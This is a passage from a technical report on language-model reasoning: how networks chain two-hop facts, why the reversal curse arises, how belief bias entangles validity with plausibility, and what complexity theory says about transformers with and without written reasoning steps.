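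Other studies of two-hop questions, which *Opening the Black Box* (2026) surveys, also find that early layers identify the bridge and later layers use it. *Layer-Order Inversion* disputes that this holds beyond two hops. It applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four hops. If the hops ran in layer order, the final answer would appear only after every bridge. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer was readable at the last word of the prompt from layer 4 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject of the question (layer 5 or 6). The paper found no such inversion on two-hop questions, so its result is consistent with the earlier finding but limits how far that finding can be extended.

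In their alternative account, shallow layers first recall many facts that the words so far make likely, including facts several hops ahead, and deeper attention layers then pick out the one that answers the question. To test whether this early recall mattered, they damaged single activations and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, damage to the shallow layers at the end of the prompt did more harm than damage at the subject, and the harm grew with the number of hops. The same damage did much less harm in Llama 3, the stronger model. They call the early recall an "intuition-like signal".

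So a model might guess some answers from the wording. A question that asks for the capital of some country narrows down the answer before the model has identified the country. The researchers kept only questions whose single hops the model knew, but unlike the filtering by Biran and colleagues, this doesn't exclude guesses from part of the question. Both models are also small by current standards. The result does show that a readable answer in a given layer doesn't prove the model has completed every step before it.

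### Facts stored as a word to output

Even if a bridge forms in time, the later layers have to be able to use it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their small transformer, which learned two-hop questions late in training, by replacing the hidden state for a bridge entity in a two-hop question with the state for the same entity from an unrelated fact. Early in training, the swap made the answer wrong, so the network's representation of an entity still depended on how the network had derived it. Later, the swap stopped affecting the answer, and accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at the same time.

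Shi argues that ordinary fine-tuning fails to produce this common code. The experiments train models on facts that contradict what they know, such as that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of the country where she holds citizenship, Qwen2.5-7B answers "Latvia" after plain fine-tuning. It recalls new facts 97% to 100% of the time, but on 213 questions in which the new fact is the first hop, it and two similar models answer only 30% correctly. The models give the bridge itself as the answer in a quarter to just over half of the errors.

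Shi first located the layers at which the second hop uses its bridge, by two tests on the unmodified model.

1. Start of the window: Shi gave the model a question that described the bridge without naming it, such as "the country of citizenship of" some person, and inserted the model's own state for the right country at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B this raised accuracy from 6% to about 20% when Shi inserted the state between layers 2 and 10. Naming the country in the question gave 34%. Insertion at late layers did not help.
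2. End of the window: Shi cut off all later words' attention to the bridge from some layer upwards. Cutting from layer 22 (of 28) kept 86% of the correct answers and cutting from layer 24 kept 99%, so the model has finished reading the bridge by about layer 24.

Shi calls these layers the reading window, and fine-tuning hardly changed the bridge inside it. At layer 24, the state for "the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship" was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before training and in only 38% after it. Fine-tuning makes the network output the new word without much changing what the middle layers pass on, as one would expect from a training objective that scores only the output.

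In Qwen2.5, replacing the bridge's state at one layer in the window with the model's own state for the new entity raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%. Accuracy rose less in Llama 3 and Qwen3, reaching 35–51%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is a cleaner test than back-patching because it changes only one vector and gives the network no extra layers. With that change, the second hop, which had seemed to be missing, often works.

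Shi then built the repair into training. Take a phrase for the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and let $h$ be the hidden state at its last token in the layer where the reading window ends. Let $e$ be the original model's state for the new entity, in the same layer, when it reads a neutral sentence such as "This is about Latvia". The added loss is the squared distance between the two, relative to the size of $e$:

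$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|h - e\|^2}{\|e\|^2}.$$

A second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, penalises changes to the same phrase about three other subjects, so that teaching the model that one skater is Latvian does not lead it to treat everyone as Latvian. The full objective adds both terms, with a weight of 3, to the usual loss on the fact. The training data contain no two-hop questions.

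| Accuracy on the 213 questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning plus written practice questions | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Shi's loss | 71% | 62% | 63% |
| Unmodified model, same chains with its original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |

The second row shows CaKE, a rival method that trains on reasoning questions another language model writes about each new fact. It does no better than plain fine-tuning on the test questions, so the models' problem was not a lack of reasoning practice. The last row gives the models' success rate with facts they learned in pre-training, and models trained with Shi's loss do better than that. The scoring is generous, since an answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it. Under a stricter rule that also rejects any answer naming the bridge or the old answer, Qwen2.5 gets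 50% with the new loss, 15% with plain fine-tuning and 35% with facts learned in pre-training.

To check that the loss works for the stated reason, Shi changed only the target. Training the bridge towards the vector that makes the model output the new word gave 22–23%, and training it towards the vector for the word as an input token gave 25–27%. Only targets that contained the model's own reading of the entity produced large gains.

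Shi's loss raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49% on the benchmark for which Balesni and colleagues named the two-hop curse, in the version where the first fact is invented and the second is real. The model could have scored at most 67%, because it didn't know all of the second facts. The method needs a state to copy, so it fits cases where the model already knows the bridge, such as Latvia. When both facts are invented, the model has no established representation of the bridge to copy, and the experiments don't show whether the method would work.

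Pre-trained facts seem to have a milder form of the same fault. Shi retrained Qwen2.5 with the new loss on facts it already knew. The model was then tested on two-hop questions with unfamiliar wording and second hops absent from that training. On questions where it knew both single facts, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Plain fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%.

### Concepts that interfere during learning

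In Shi's experiments, changing one fact also damaged others. Qwen2.5 kept only 42% of its correct answers about other subjects of the same relation after plain fine-tuning on a single fact, and 66% after fine-tuning with the new loss. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) analyses how learning about one concept can disturb another, and connects this to the reversal curse.

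Two proposed causes could explain why a model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" can fail to complete "Mary Stone's husband is". The first is that the model represents the same person inconsistently. A transformer's lower layers identify a person it reads about, its upper layers form the name it is about to output, and nothing forces the two representations to match. Training on the first sentence links the input representation of Tom to the output representation of Mary, but the reversed sentence starts from the input representation of Mary. The second cause is entanglement: the network doesn't store each concept separately, so changing one can change another.

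The second claim follows from a short calculation. Suppose an MLP layer turns names into concepts. Its hidden neurons have activations $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots)$ for concept $a$ and $\beta$ for concept $b$, and neuron $i$ writes the vector $v_i$ into the output. The concepts are then the sums

$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad b = \sum_i \beta_i v_i.$$

Training can't adjust $a$ directly, only the weights $v_i$, which both concepts share. The loss $L$ has gradients $g_a = \partial L/\partial a$ and $g_b = \partial L/\partial b$ with respect to the two concepts. Since $v_i$ affects $a$ in proportion to $\alpha_i$ and $b$ in proportion to $\beta_i$, the chain rule gives the gradient for $v_i$ as $\alpha_i g_a + \beta_i g_b$.

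A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes each $v_i$ by $-\eta$ times this gradient. The change in $a$ is the sum of those changes, each multiplied by $\alpha_i$:

$$\Delta a = -\eta \sum_i \alpha_i (\alpha_i g_a + \beta_i g_b) = -\eta \|\alpha\|^2 g_a - \eta\, (\alpha^T \beta)\, g_b.$$

The first term is the change the training step should make to $a$. The second is a change to $a$ caused by $b$, and its size depends on $\alpha^T\beta$, the overlap between the two sets of active neurons.

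Take three neurons with $\alpha = (1,1,0)$ and $\beta = (0,1,1)$, so that the concepts share the middle one. Then $\|\alpha\|^2 = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2$ and $\alpha^T\beta = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1$, which gives

$$\Delta a = -2\eta\, g_a - \eta\, g_b.$$

So $a$'s own gradient moves it two units, and $b$'s gradient moves it one. If the two gradients are equal and opposite, half of what the network should have learned about $a$ is lost. If the training text is only about $b$, the first term is zero and $a$ still moves, half as far as $b$ does. With $\beta = (0,0,1)$ there would be no overlap and no interference. The calculation leaves out parts of a real network, such as the residual connection that carries each state forward, and treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed, although training changes them too.

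To separate this problem from the reversal rule itself, Wang and Sun first trained standard transformers on facts in which each entity was represented by its own vector, which training could adjust directly, instead of a name. The networks saw both directions of the facts about one group of entities but only one direction of each fact about another group, and had to supply the missing direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a correct first choice scores 1, a correct second choice ½ and so on, was between 0.81 and 0.98 for networks with 1 to 18 layers and 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the first group. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the best result from 3 million training steps. Still, they show that a transformer can learn to reverse facts it has stored, even though the same kind of network gets none right when it works with names.

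In the next experiment, each entity had a two-word name, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each word. Networks trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next word, scored 0.0% on the reversed facts at every depth. To remove the inconsistency, the researchers changed the design so that the network predicted the concept itself, using the same internal code it used when reading. This design learned reversal, but its accuracy fell with more layers and with more entities sharing each word. In the deeper versions, accuracy was nearly zero once 20 entities shared a word.

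Making the network wider, which should reduce the overlap between names, helped only a little. Replacing part of it with a memory layer that gives each name nearly separate neurons helped a lot, although two wide ordinary layers had almost as many parameters (61.1 million against 61.4 million). Overlap therefore seems to matter more than size. However, a network with ordinary next-word training still failed completely with the memory layer. Overlapping names hinder a network that can already learn reversal, but the experiments do not show that they cause the reversal curse in the language models people use, where inconsistency is the better-supported cause.

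In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for a shared representation of a fact and its reverse in models that had overcome the reversal curse through fill-in-the-blank training. On Berglund's invented celebrities, BERT-large answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly, and Gemma 3 4B, a Google model trained with a masking method, answered 45.0%. Both scored 0% if the training never required them to fill in the first-named entity. The hidden states for the forward and reverse versions of a fact were far apart.

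They also used a probe to look for a subtler link between a fact and its reverse. If a network reversed facts by a general operation, subtracting the reverse state from the forward one should give a recognisable kind of vector, much as "king" minus "man" resembles "queen" minus "woman". The probe could not distinguish these differences from the difference between a fact and an unrelated one in Gemma, or between two facts about the same subject in BERT. The models appear to have stored each fact twice, once in each direction. The probe would miss a more complicated, nonlinear rule, but this evidence suggests that a model can stop making the reversal error without learning to reverse facts.

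Wang and Sun modified a network to store facts in one piece and tested it on sets of 400 to 6,500 simple facts of the kind "X equals 5" and "X plus Y equals Z". The questions asked for a value three steps away from the known ones. The network, which learned the facts in its weights, scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts and reasoned at length. The comparison favours the modified network, because Wang and Sun designed it for such problems and knew in advance where its concepts would be. They also warn that its memory layer assumes one name per concept and would struggle with synonyms.

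### Validity mixed with plausibility

A syllogism's premises are in the prompt, so judging its validity requires no stored facts. A model, like a person, can still accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause in the hidden states of ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

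They wrote 1,280 syllogisms about everyday categories, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, and asked whether each argument was valid. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, though its conclusion is false. To measure the influence of belief, they split the arguments into four groups and compared accuracy $A$ between them. The subscript V stands for valid, I for invalid, P for a plausible conclusion and N for an implausible one:

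$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(A_{VP} - A_{VN}) + (A_{IN} - A_{IP})\Big].$$

The first bracket is how much more accurate the model is on valid arguments when the conclusion is believable. The second is how much more accurate it is on invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable. A content effect (CE) of 0 means that believability does not affect accuracy, and 1 means that the model judges only whether the conclusion is believable. These results are for Qwen2.5-32B.

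| Arguments | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 |

For immediate answers, the content effect is ½ × [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014 with written reasoning. The effect in immediate answers ranged from 0.418 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.063 in Qwen3-32B, so some models show little belief bias even when they answer immediately.

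Bertolazzi and colleagues then computed a validity vector by subtracting the average hidden state over the arguments a model judged invalid from the average over those it judged valid. They made a plausibility vector the same way, using the models' answers about whether the conclusions on their own were true. In the late layers, adding or subtracting either vector flipped nearly all the judgments it was meant to control, but in the early layers it had almost no effect.

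The validity and plausibility vectors point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.53 and 0.64 (the paper also gives 0.48 as the lower end). The researchers also made vectors for two unrelated judgments, whether a request is harmless and whether one category includes another. These vectors had similarities to the validity vector of about 0.1 and −0.15, respectively. In some late layers, adding the plausibility vector changed models' verdicts on whether an argument was valid, and adding the validity vector changed their verdicts on whether a statement was true.

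The vectors might overlap partly because of a general yes-or-no signal near the output, rather than a confusion of logic with belief, since "valid" and "true" both express approval and "invalid" and "false" both express rejection. The two control judgments do not test this well, because neither involves deciding whether something is correct. But the link to behaviour counts against so simple an explanation. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was larger by about 0.056 for every 0.1 increase in similarity between the vectors (p = 0.017).

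The researchers also reduced the bias directly. They subtracted the average hidden state during the plausibility task from the average during the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the hidden state at one layer. This lowered the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers from 0.348 to 0.072 and in Qwen3-14B's from 0.213 to 0.043. They chose the layer based on its results, so these figures are best cases.

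Accuracy is the more revealing figure. In Qwen2.5-32B it went from 81.6% to only 82.2%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they no longer leaned towards believable conclusions. Written reasoning raised it to 94.6%. Removing the pull of belief and improving the logic are therefore different things, at least in this model. (For Qwen3-14B the paper reports a rise from 86.5% to 96.7%, but it gives exactly the same 96.7% for written reasoning, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

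Other researchers have steered models in related ways. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering reduced the content effect and improved formal reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses small networks to convert the model's internal state for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" into the state for "All X need Y". Both papers support the idea that the form of an argument is available inside the models and that its content interferes with their reasoning.

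The reason the directions overlap is still uncertain. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most arguments in ordinary text are sound, so the training data contains few valid arguments with false premises and does little to teach a model to distinguish validity from truth.

Researchers use "entangled" for both this overlap and the interference that Wang and Sun describe, but the two are different. Wang and Sun mean that two concepts use the same neurons, so training on one changes the other. They add that shared structure is harmless, and often useful, once training is over. Bertolazzi and colleagues mean that two directions in the finished model are nearly the same, so a judgment about one is affected by the other even without further training.

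Shared neurons and overlapping vectors can each occur without the other. In the three-neuron example, let the neurons write $v_1 = (1,0)$, $v_2 = (0,0)$ and $v_3 = (0,1)$. Then $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,1)$ are perpendicular, but training on one still moves the other because they share the middle neuron. Now let $\alpha = (1,0,0)$, $\beta = (0,0,1)$ and $v_1 = v_3 = (1,0)$. The concepts share no neurons, so they do not interfere in learning, but their vectors are identical, so no later layer could distinguish them. Separate memory for each concept would not fix the identical vectors, and a steering vector would not fix the interference in learning.

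### What becomes of the two systems

An account of a network's internals does not automatically refute a psychological one. Both can be true, just as a gas has a temperature and also consists of moving molecules. But the psychological account has to describe something real in the network and make correct predictions. The idea that language models have only a fast, associative System 1 meets both conditions for some failures but not for others.

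The System 1 and System 2 account explains failed chaining poorly. Shi found that replacing one vector helped and practice questions did not, the opposite of what we would expect if the models lacked the ability to reason. Biran's account is closer to the popular picture, since a network that runs out of layers resembles a person who runs out of time, but Shi's patch worked without adding layers. An older psychological theory fits best. As Roitman summarises it, Evans proposed in the 1980s that a first process selects what a person attends to and a second reasons over that selection, without access to what the first left out. A second hop that works correctly on the wrong country is similar, except that both stages occur in a single forward pass.

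The dual-process account does not explain interference between names. People also confuse others with similar names, but the theory does not predict that a network will learn reversal when each entity has its own vector and fail when entities have names. For this failure, the findings about the network's internals replace the dual-process account as the explanation.

For belief bias, these findings mostly describe the same behavior at another level. The models' errors lean the same way as people's, and a candidate mechanism is that the networks' signals for validity and plausibility point in similar directions. One set of late layers weighs both signals, which fits the single-process alternative that Evans and Stanovich took seriously for people, rather than a two-system account.

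Written reasoning reduced the content effect in nearly every model, but the similarity between the vectors did not differ significantly between immediate and written answers (p = 0.625). A defender of two systems could say they expect this, because deliberation overrules an intuition without removing it. People who accept that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller still feel drawn to the other answer. The single-process theory explains the result equally well, since the same weights produce the answer in both cases and only the text before it differs. Bertolazzi and colleagues noticed that after written reasoning the states for "valid" and "invalid" lay further from the boundary between them. Plausibility may therefore shift the states as much as before but change the answer less often. They measured only the last state before the answer, so what happens during the written steps is unknown.

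The intuition-like signal in *Layer-Order Inversion* makes the labels "System 1" and "System 2" harder to apply to transformers. Immediate answers are supposed to come from System 1, which is intuitive, but a single pass seems to contain both a guess from the wording and a chain of lookups, in proportions that depend on the model and the question.

Evidence from inside neural networks weighs most against the claim that they are System 1 by nature. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks on patterns of arbitrary tokens. After one example of the form ABA or ABB, the network had to complete a second one by the same rule. Their transformers developed attention components whose output represented a token's role, A or B, regardless of which token filled it. This is close to what psychologists mean by a variable. Earlier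 work had found such components in pre-trained language models.

To measure how much a network relied on these roles, Li and Webb swapped its average states for roles A and B and counted how often its answer changed to the one the other rule required. This almost never happened with 200 training examples and always happened with 100,000. A network that learned two rules over 100 tokens completed new patterns correctly, but the swap changed its answer only 5% of the time, compared with 95% for ten rules. Such a network could also start with a solution based on statistics about individual tokens and switch to one based on roles after much longer training.

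The researchers expected the transformer's design to matter, but it hardly did. Networks with key parts of attention removed developed the same signs of symbol use, and so did a plain MLP with no attention at all. The variety of the training data mattered much more. The same network can therefore be associative or rule-following, depending on its training data and how long it trains. The task is tiny and involves no stored facts, so it cannot show how often a full-sized language model uses roles when it reasons about the world.

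## What theory says a language model can infer

Experiments show what particular networks did, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every network of a certain design, including ones nobody has trained, as long as its assumptions hold. Some proofs concern representation, meaning whether any setting of the weights would make a network give the right answers. Others concern learning, meaning whether training would find such a setting. A network must be able to represent a rule in order to learn it, but training may still fail to teach it the rule.

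### Layers and written steps

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a prompt lists a series of swaps (the first cup with the third, the second with the fifth, and so on). A person follows the ball one swap at a time, and each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer that answers immediately has to do all this in a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, each token it writes adds another pass through the layers, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the number of swaps.

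The limit is looser for some sequences, because a network can work on their parts in parallel. Two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, and five cups have only 120 possible rearrangements. A network could combine the swaps in pairs in one layer, combine the results in pairs in the next, and so on. An idealised 28-layer network that did this in every layer could follow $2^{28}$ swaps, or about 268 million. Chains of stored facts, such as the birthplace of a person's manager's mother, are harder to shorten, because a table of the combined facts would need an entry for every person. Unless the network has memorised such a table, it needs at least one layer per hop. Two hops are still far below the limit for 28 layers. The two-hop failures described earlier seem to come from which layers hold which facts, and training determines that.

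Theorists express limits of this kind with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources they need as the input gets longer.

| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates | Does the word "bird" occur in the prompt? |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Does the sentence contain an odd number of negations? |
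| NC¹ | two-input gates, in a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Where is the ball after the swaps? |
| L | a program that can remember only a few positions in the input | Who is at the top of Anna's chain of managers? |
| NL | the same, if the program always guessed the right turning | Is there a route from A to B on a map of one-way streets? |
| P | a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length | Does a conclusion follow from rules such as "if A and B, then C"? |

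Each class contains the ones above it. Theorists have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰. A standard conjecture is that the classes further down are larger than TC⁰, and most of the results below depend on it.

Earlier work had shown that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what written steps add. For an input of length $n$ and $t(n)$ written steps, they proved

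$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

Here $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps. The left side means that $t$ written steps are enough to do whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in $t$ steps. The proof uses a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine. In the cup problem, each step would need the ball's position, which is the token the transformer has just written, and the next swap, which attention finds in the prompt. A table of 50 entries (five positions times ten possible swaps) then gives the new position. For a full Turing machine, each token records a change to the machine's memory, and attention finds the latest change at the relevant place.

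The right side holds because a computer that simulates the transformer needs to store little more than the text written so far. Together, the two sides show how the benefit depends on the length of the chain:

- If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer stays within L. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific reasoning problem on which so few steps would help.
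- If the number grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can solve the cup problem and any other that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states.
- If it grows with the square of the input's length, a transformer can find routes through one-way streets.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The last row of the table matters most for deduction, because "if it is a raven, it is a bird" and "if it is a bird, it has wings" are rules of that form. Deciding what follows from such rules is among the hardest problems in P. If the conjecture is right, no transformer can do this immediately for lists of rules of every length, however much training it gets, but some transformer can do it by writing out enough steps.

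*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in AC⁰ when they answer immediately. With $T$ written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues had shown in 2023 that written steps let transformers solve a problem in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) that they probably cannot solve without them.

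What a network can infer immediately can depend on how many bits it uses for each number. Suppose a sentence begins by repeating "It is not true that" any number of times. Its truth depends on whether the number of negations is odd. No AC⁰ circuit can work this out for every length, so a network with fixed precision cannot judge all such sentences immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision grow slowly with the length of the input, which removes this obstacle because the network can then count the negations. Both kinds of network can judge the sentence easily if they write "true" or "false" after each negation.

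Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also need an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, and a slightly non-standard way of rescaling the hidden states. These assumptions affect what written steps can achieve, but the limits hold without them. The conjecture about the classes is probably true, but a proof may be far off. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that even this result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

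These results have limited bearing on current models because they describe what happens as the input grows without end and do not give the length at which a particular network starts to fail. They also apply mainly to immediate answers, whereas the leading models now write out their reasoning on hard problems.

These results do bear on the neural-versus-symbolic reading, which holds that neural networks are System 1 by nature. For any symbolic program that runs in polynomial time, including one that applies if-then rules, some transformer can imitate it step by step. The reading is therefore false as a claim about what networks can represent, and its defenders would have to argue that training does not find such networks. The results give some support to the written-reasoning reading, because writing makes new kinds of problems solvable. However, Merrill and Sabharwal treat written steps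 as a resource like time or memory, and the proofs do not establish a point where a second system begins.

### Good averages and exact rules

Training reduces a model's average error on text like its training data, whereas a deduction is sound only if every step is correct. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that this mismatch explains why models that do well on benchmarks still fail at simple logic. Let $\ell(x,\theta)$ be 0 if a model with weights $\theta$ answers question $x$ correctly and 1 if it does not. In simplified form, the two goals are

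$$\text{average error: } \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\,[\ell(x,\theta)] \qquad\qquad \text{exact error: } \; \sup_{x}\, \ell(x,\theta).$$

Average-case error is the error rate on questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$. Worst-case error is the highest error on any question, so a single wrong answer makes it 1. A model that learns exactly answers every well-formed question correctly, including kinds that are rare in training.

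Their example is a network that compares two numbers of 20 binary digits each. One rule is "answer yes if the left number is greater than the right", and another is "answer yes if it is greater or equal". The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one random pair out of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. A network that learned the wrong rule would get every tie wrong, but its error rate on random pairs would be only about one in a million.

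György and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. With fewer than half as many random examples as there are possible numbers (524,288 in this case), there is at least one of the two rules for which any learning method has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing wrongly. This is because the examples probably include no tie, and without one the learner can only guess which rule is correct.

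This does not rule out a learning method that happens to favour the right rule, but ordinary networks trained by gradient descent do not favour it. Swapping the two numbers in every example and flipping every answer turns one rule into the other. Training treats both versions of the data alike, so it cannot prefer either rule. György and colleagues say a similar result applies to transformers.

Something similar may happen with belief bias. If valid arguments with absurd conclusions are as rare in ordinary text as Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest, they are like the ties, and a model that relied partly on believability would incur little extra loss in pre-training.

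The theorem assumes that examples arrive at random, and well-chosen examples can do far better. György and colleagues prove that at most 82 chosen examples are enough to teach the exact rule to the simplest kind of classifier in the number problem. More powerful learners need larger sets, and nobody knows how to find the smallest set for a language model. György and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Van den Broeck, who started with a transformer that solved a type of logic problem exactly. Ordinary next-token training on examples of the same problem could destroy that solution, so training may not preserve a rule even when the network can represent it and starts out with it.

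György and colleagues consider the objection that current methods already work, since developers keep adding data wherever models fail and may eventually cover everything that matters. They reply that rare mistakes become a safety problem as models gain more control over real actions. Their examples of failure, such as GPT-4 solving 0.6% of a set of travel-planning problems, are now old, and the objection has become stronger. An internal research version of Claude found the proof in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and Anthropic formalised it in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A network trained to minimise average error can evidently help produce long and entirely correct deductions. The theorem still holds, because one correct proof doesn't rule out errors on other questions.

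### What a proof about reversal requires

Zhu and colleagues proved in 2024 that transformers cannot learn to reverse facts, but Wang and Sun note that the result holds only under special settings and assumptions. A toy model shows why these conditions matter.

Suppose a network is only a table $W$, in which $W_{A,B}$ is the score for $B$ as the next item after $A$. The scores in row $A$ determine the probabilities of what follows $A$. Training on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" changes only the row for Tereshkova. The model learns nothing about who the first woman in space was, because that answer depends on the row for "first woman in space", which stays the same however long training continues.

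Suppose each entity has a single vector $x$, which the network uses both to read the entity and to predict it, and the score is $W_{A,B} = x_A \cdot x_B$. The score for $B$ after $A$ then always equals the score for $A$ after $B$, so training in one direction also trains the other. But the model would also wrongly infer "Russia is smaller than Brazil" from "Brazil is smaller than Russia".

Whether a network can learn reversal thus depends on how it represents entities. This matches Wang and Sun's experiments, in which transformers learned reversal when each entity had its own vector and failed when entities were represented by names. A proof that one kind of network cannot learn reversal does not show that transformers in general cannot.

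### Errors over a long chain

Even a very reliable step is not reliable enough if a deduction needs many of them. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $k$ steps are all right with probability $p^k$. For 100 steps at 99% reliability,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.366,$$

so about 37% of the chains contain no error. At 99.9% per step the figure is 90%, and reaching 95% would take a reliability of about 99.95%. This is the main argument that written reasoning cannot make up for unreliable steps, and it depends on two assumptions that often fail: that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them.

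Errors may cluster in a few problems. Suppose a model gets every step wrong on one problem in a hundred and every step right on the other 99. Its reliability per step is still 99%, but 99% of its 100-step chains are correct, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent. Per-step reliability alone is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on long chains.

A model may also notice an error and go back. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and makes the model try again after each rejection. The probability that an accepted step is right becomes

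$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.1} \approx 0.999,$$

and the probability that all 100 steps are right rises from 37% to about 90%. Checking only the final answer can work too. With ten independent attempts at the whole chain, the probability that at least one is right is $1 - 0.634^{10}$, or about 99%, provided that the check can identify the right one.

György and colleagues recommend this approach, and suggest that training a network to recognise a correct solution may be easier than training it to find one. But such a verifier also learns statistically, so it may make the same mistakes as the first network. A model that misinterprets the word "unless" will probably do so again on a second attempt and while checking. A formal proof checker doesn't have this weakness, but it works only on problems that someone has translated correctly into its language.

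### How much consistency is reasonable to expect

The work needed to check for contradictions grows very quickly with the number of statements. Twenty statements that can each be true or false have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible combinations of truth values, and in the worst case a simple checker has to try them all before it can report that none fits. A computer does this in well under a second. With 300 statements there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

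Cleverer methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast on every input. The standard version of the problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all hold at once. A method that solved 3-SAT quickly in every case would prove that P equals NP. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the P versus NP question is still open and that he believes P and NP are different.

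However, the computation needed is less than theorists had long assumed. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a proof by OpenAI that 3-SAT does not need exponential time. Anthropic proved the same result independently enough to publish it in its own paper. The result makes no practical difference so far. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

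Worst cases are also uncommon. Fortnow remarks in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people rarely meet a satisfiability problem that current programs cannot solve unless they look for one.

So the difficulty of the general problem is a poor explanation for most of the contradictions in this report. A model that affirms both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not has contradicted itself on a single statement. The raven argument involves three simple statements, which have only eight combinations of truth values. A system can also stay consistent without any search if it settles on one answer to each simple question and works out "not", "and" and "or" from those answers. It can then never contradict itself, because all its answers describe one possible world, though it may be wrong about the world, like Model B in the first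 table of this report. Finding a possible world that fits many complicated conditions at once is the hard part.

Deductive closure would require logical omniscience, which is a problem even for theories of human belief. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, usually represents a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds the person has not ruled out. The person believes a statement if it is true in all those worlds. If $P$ and "if $P$ then $Q$" are both true in all of them, then so is $Q$, and the person automatically believes $Q$. On this definition, anyone who accepts the usual axioms of mathematics already believes every theorem that follows from them. Mathematicians worked with those axioms for about a century before the Riemann hypothesis was proved from them in November 2026.

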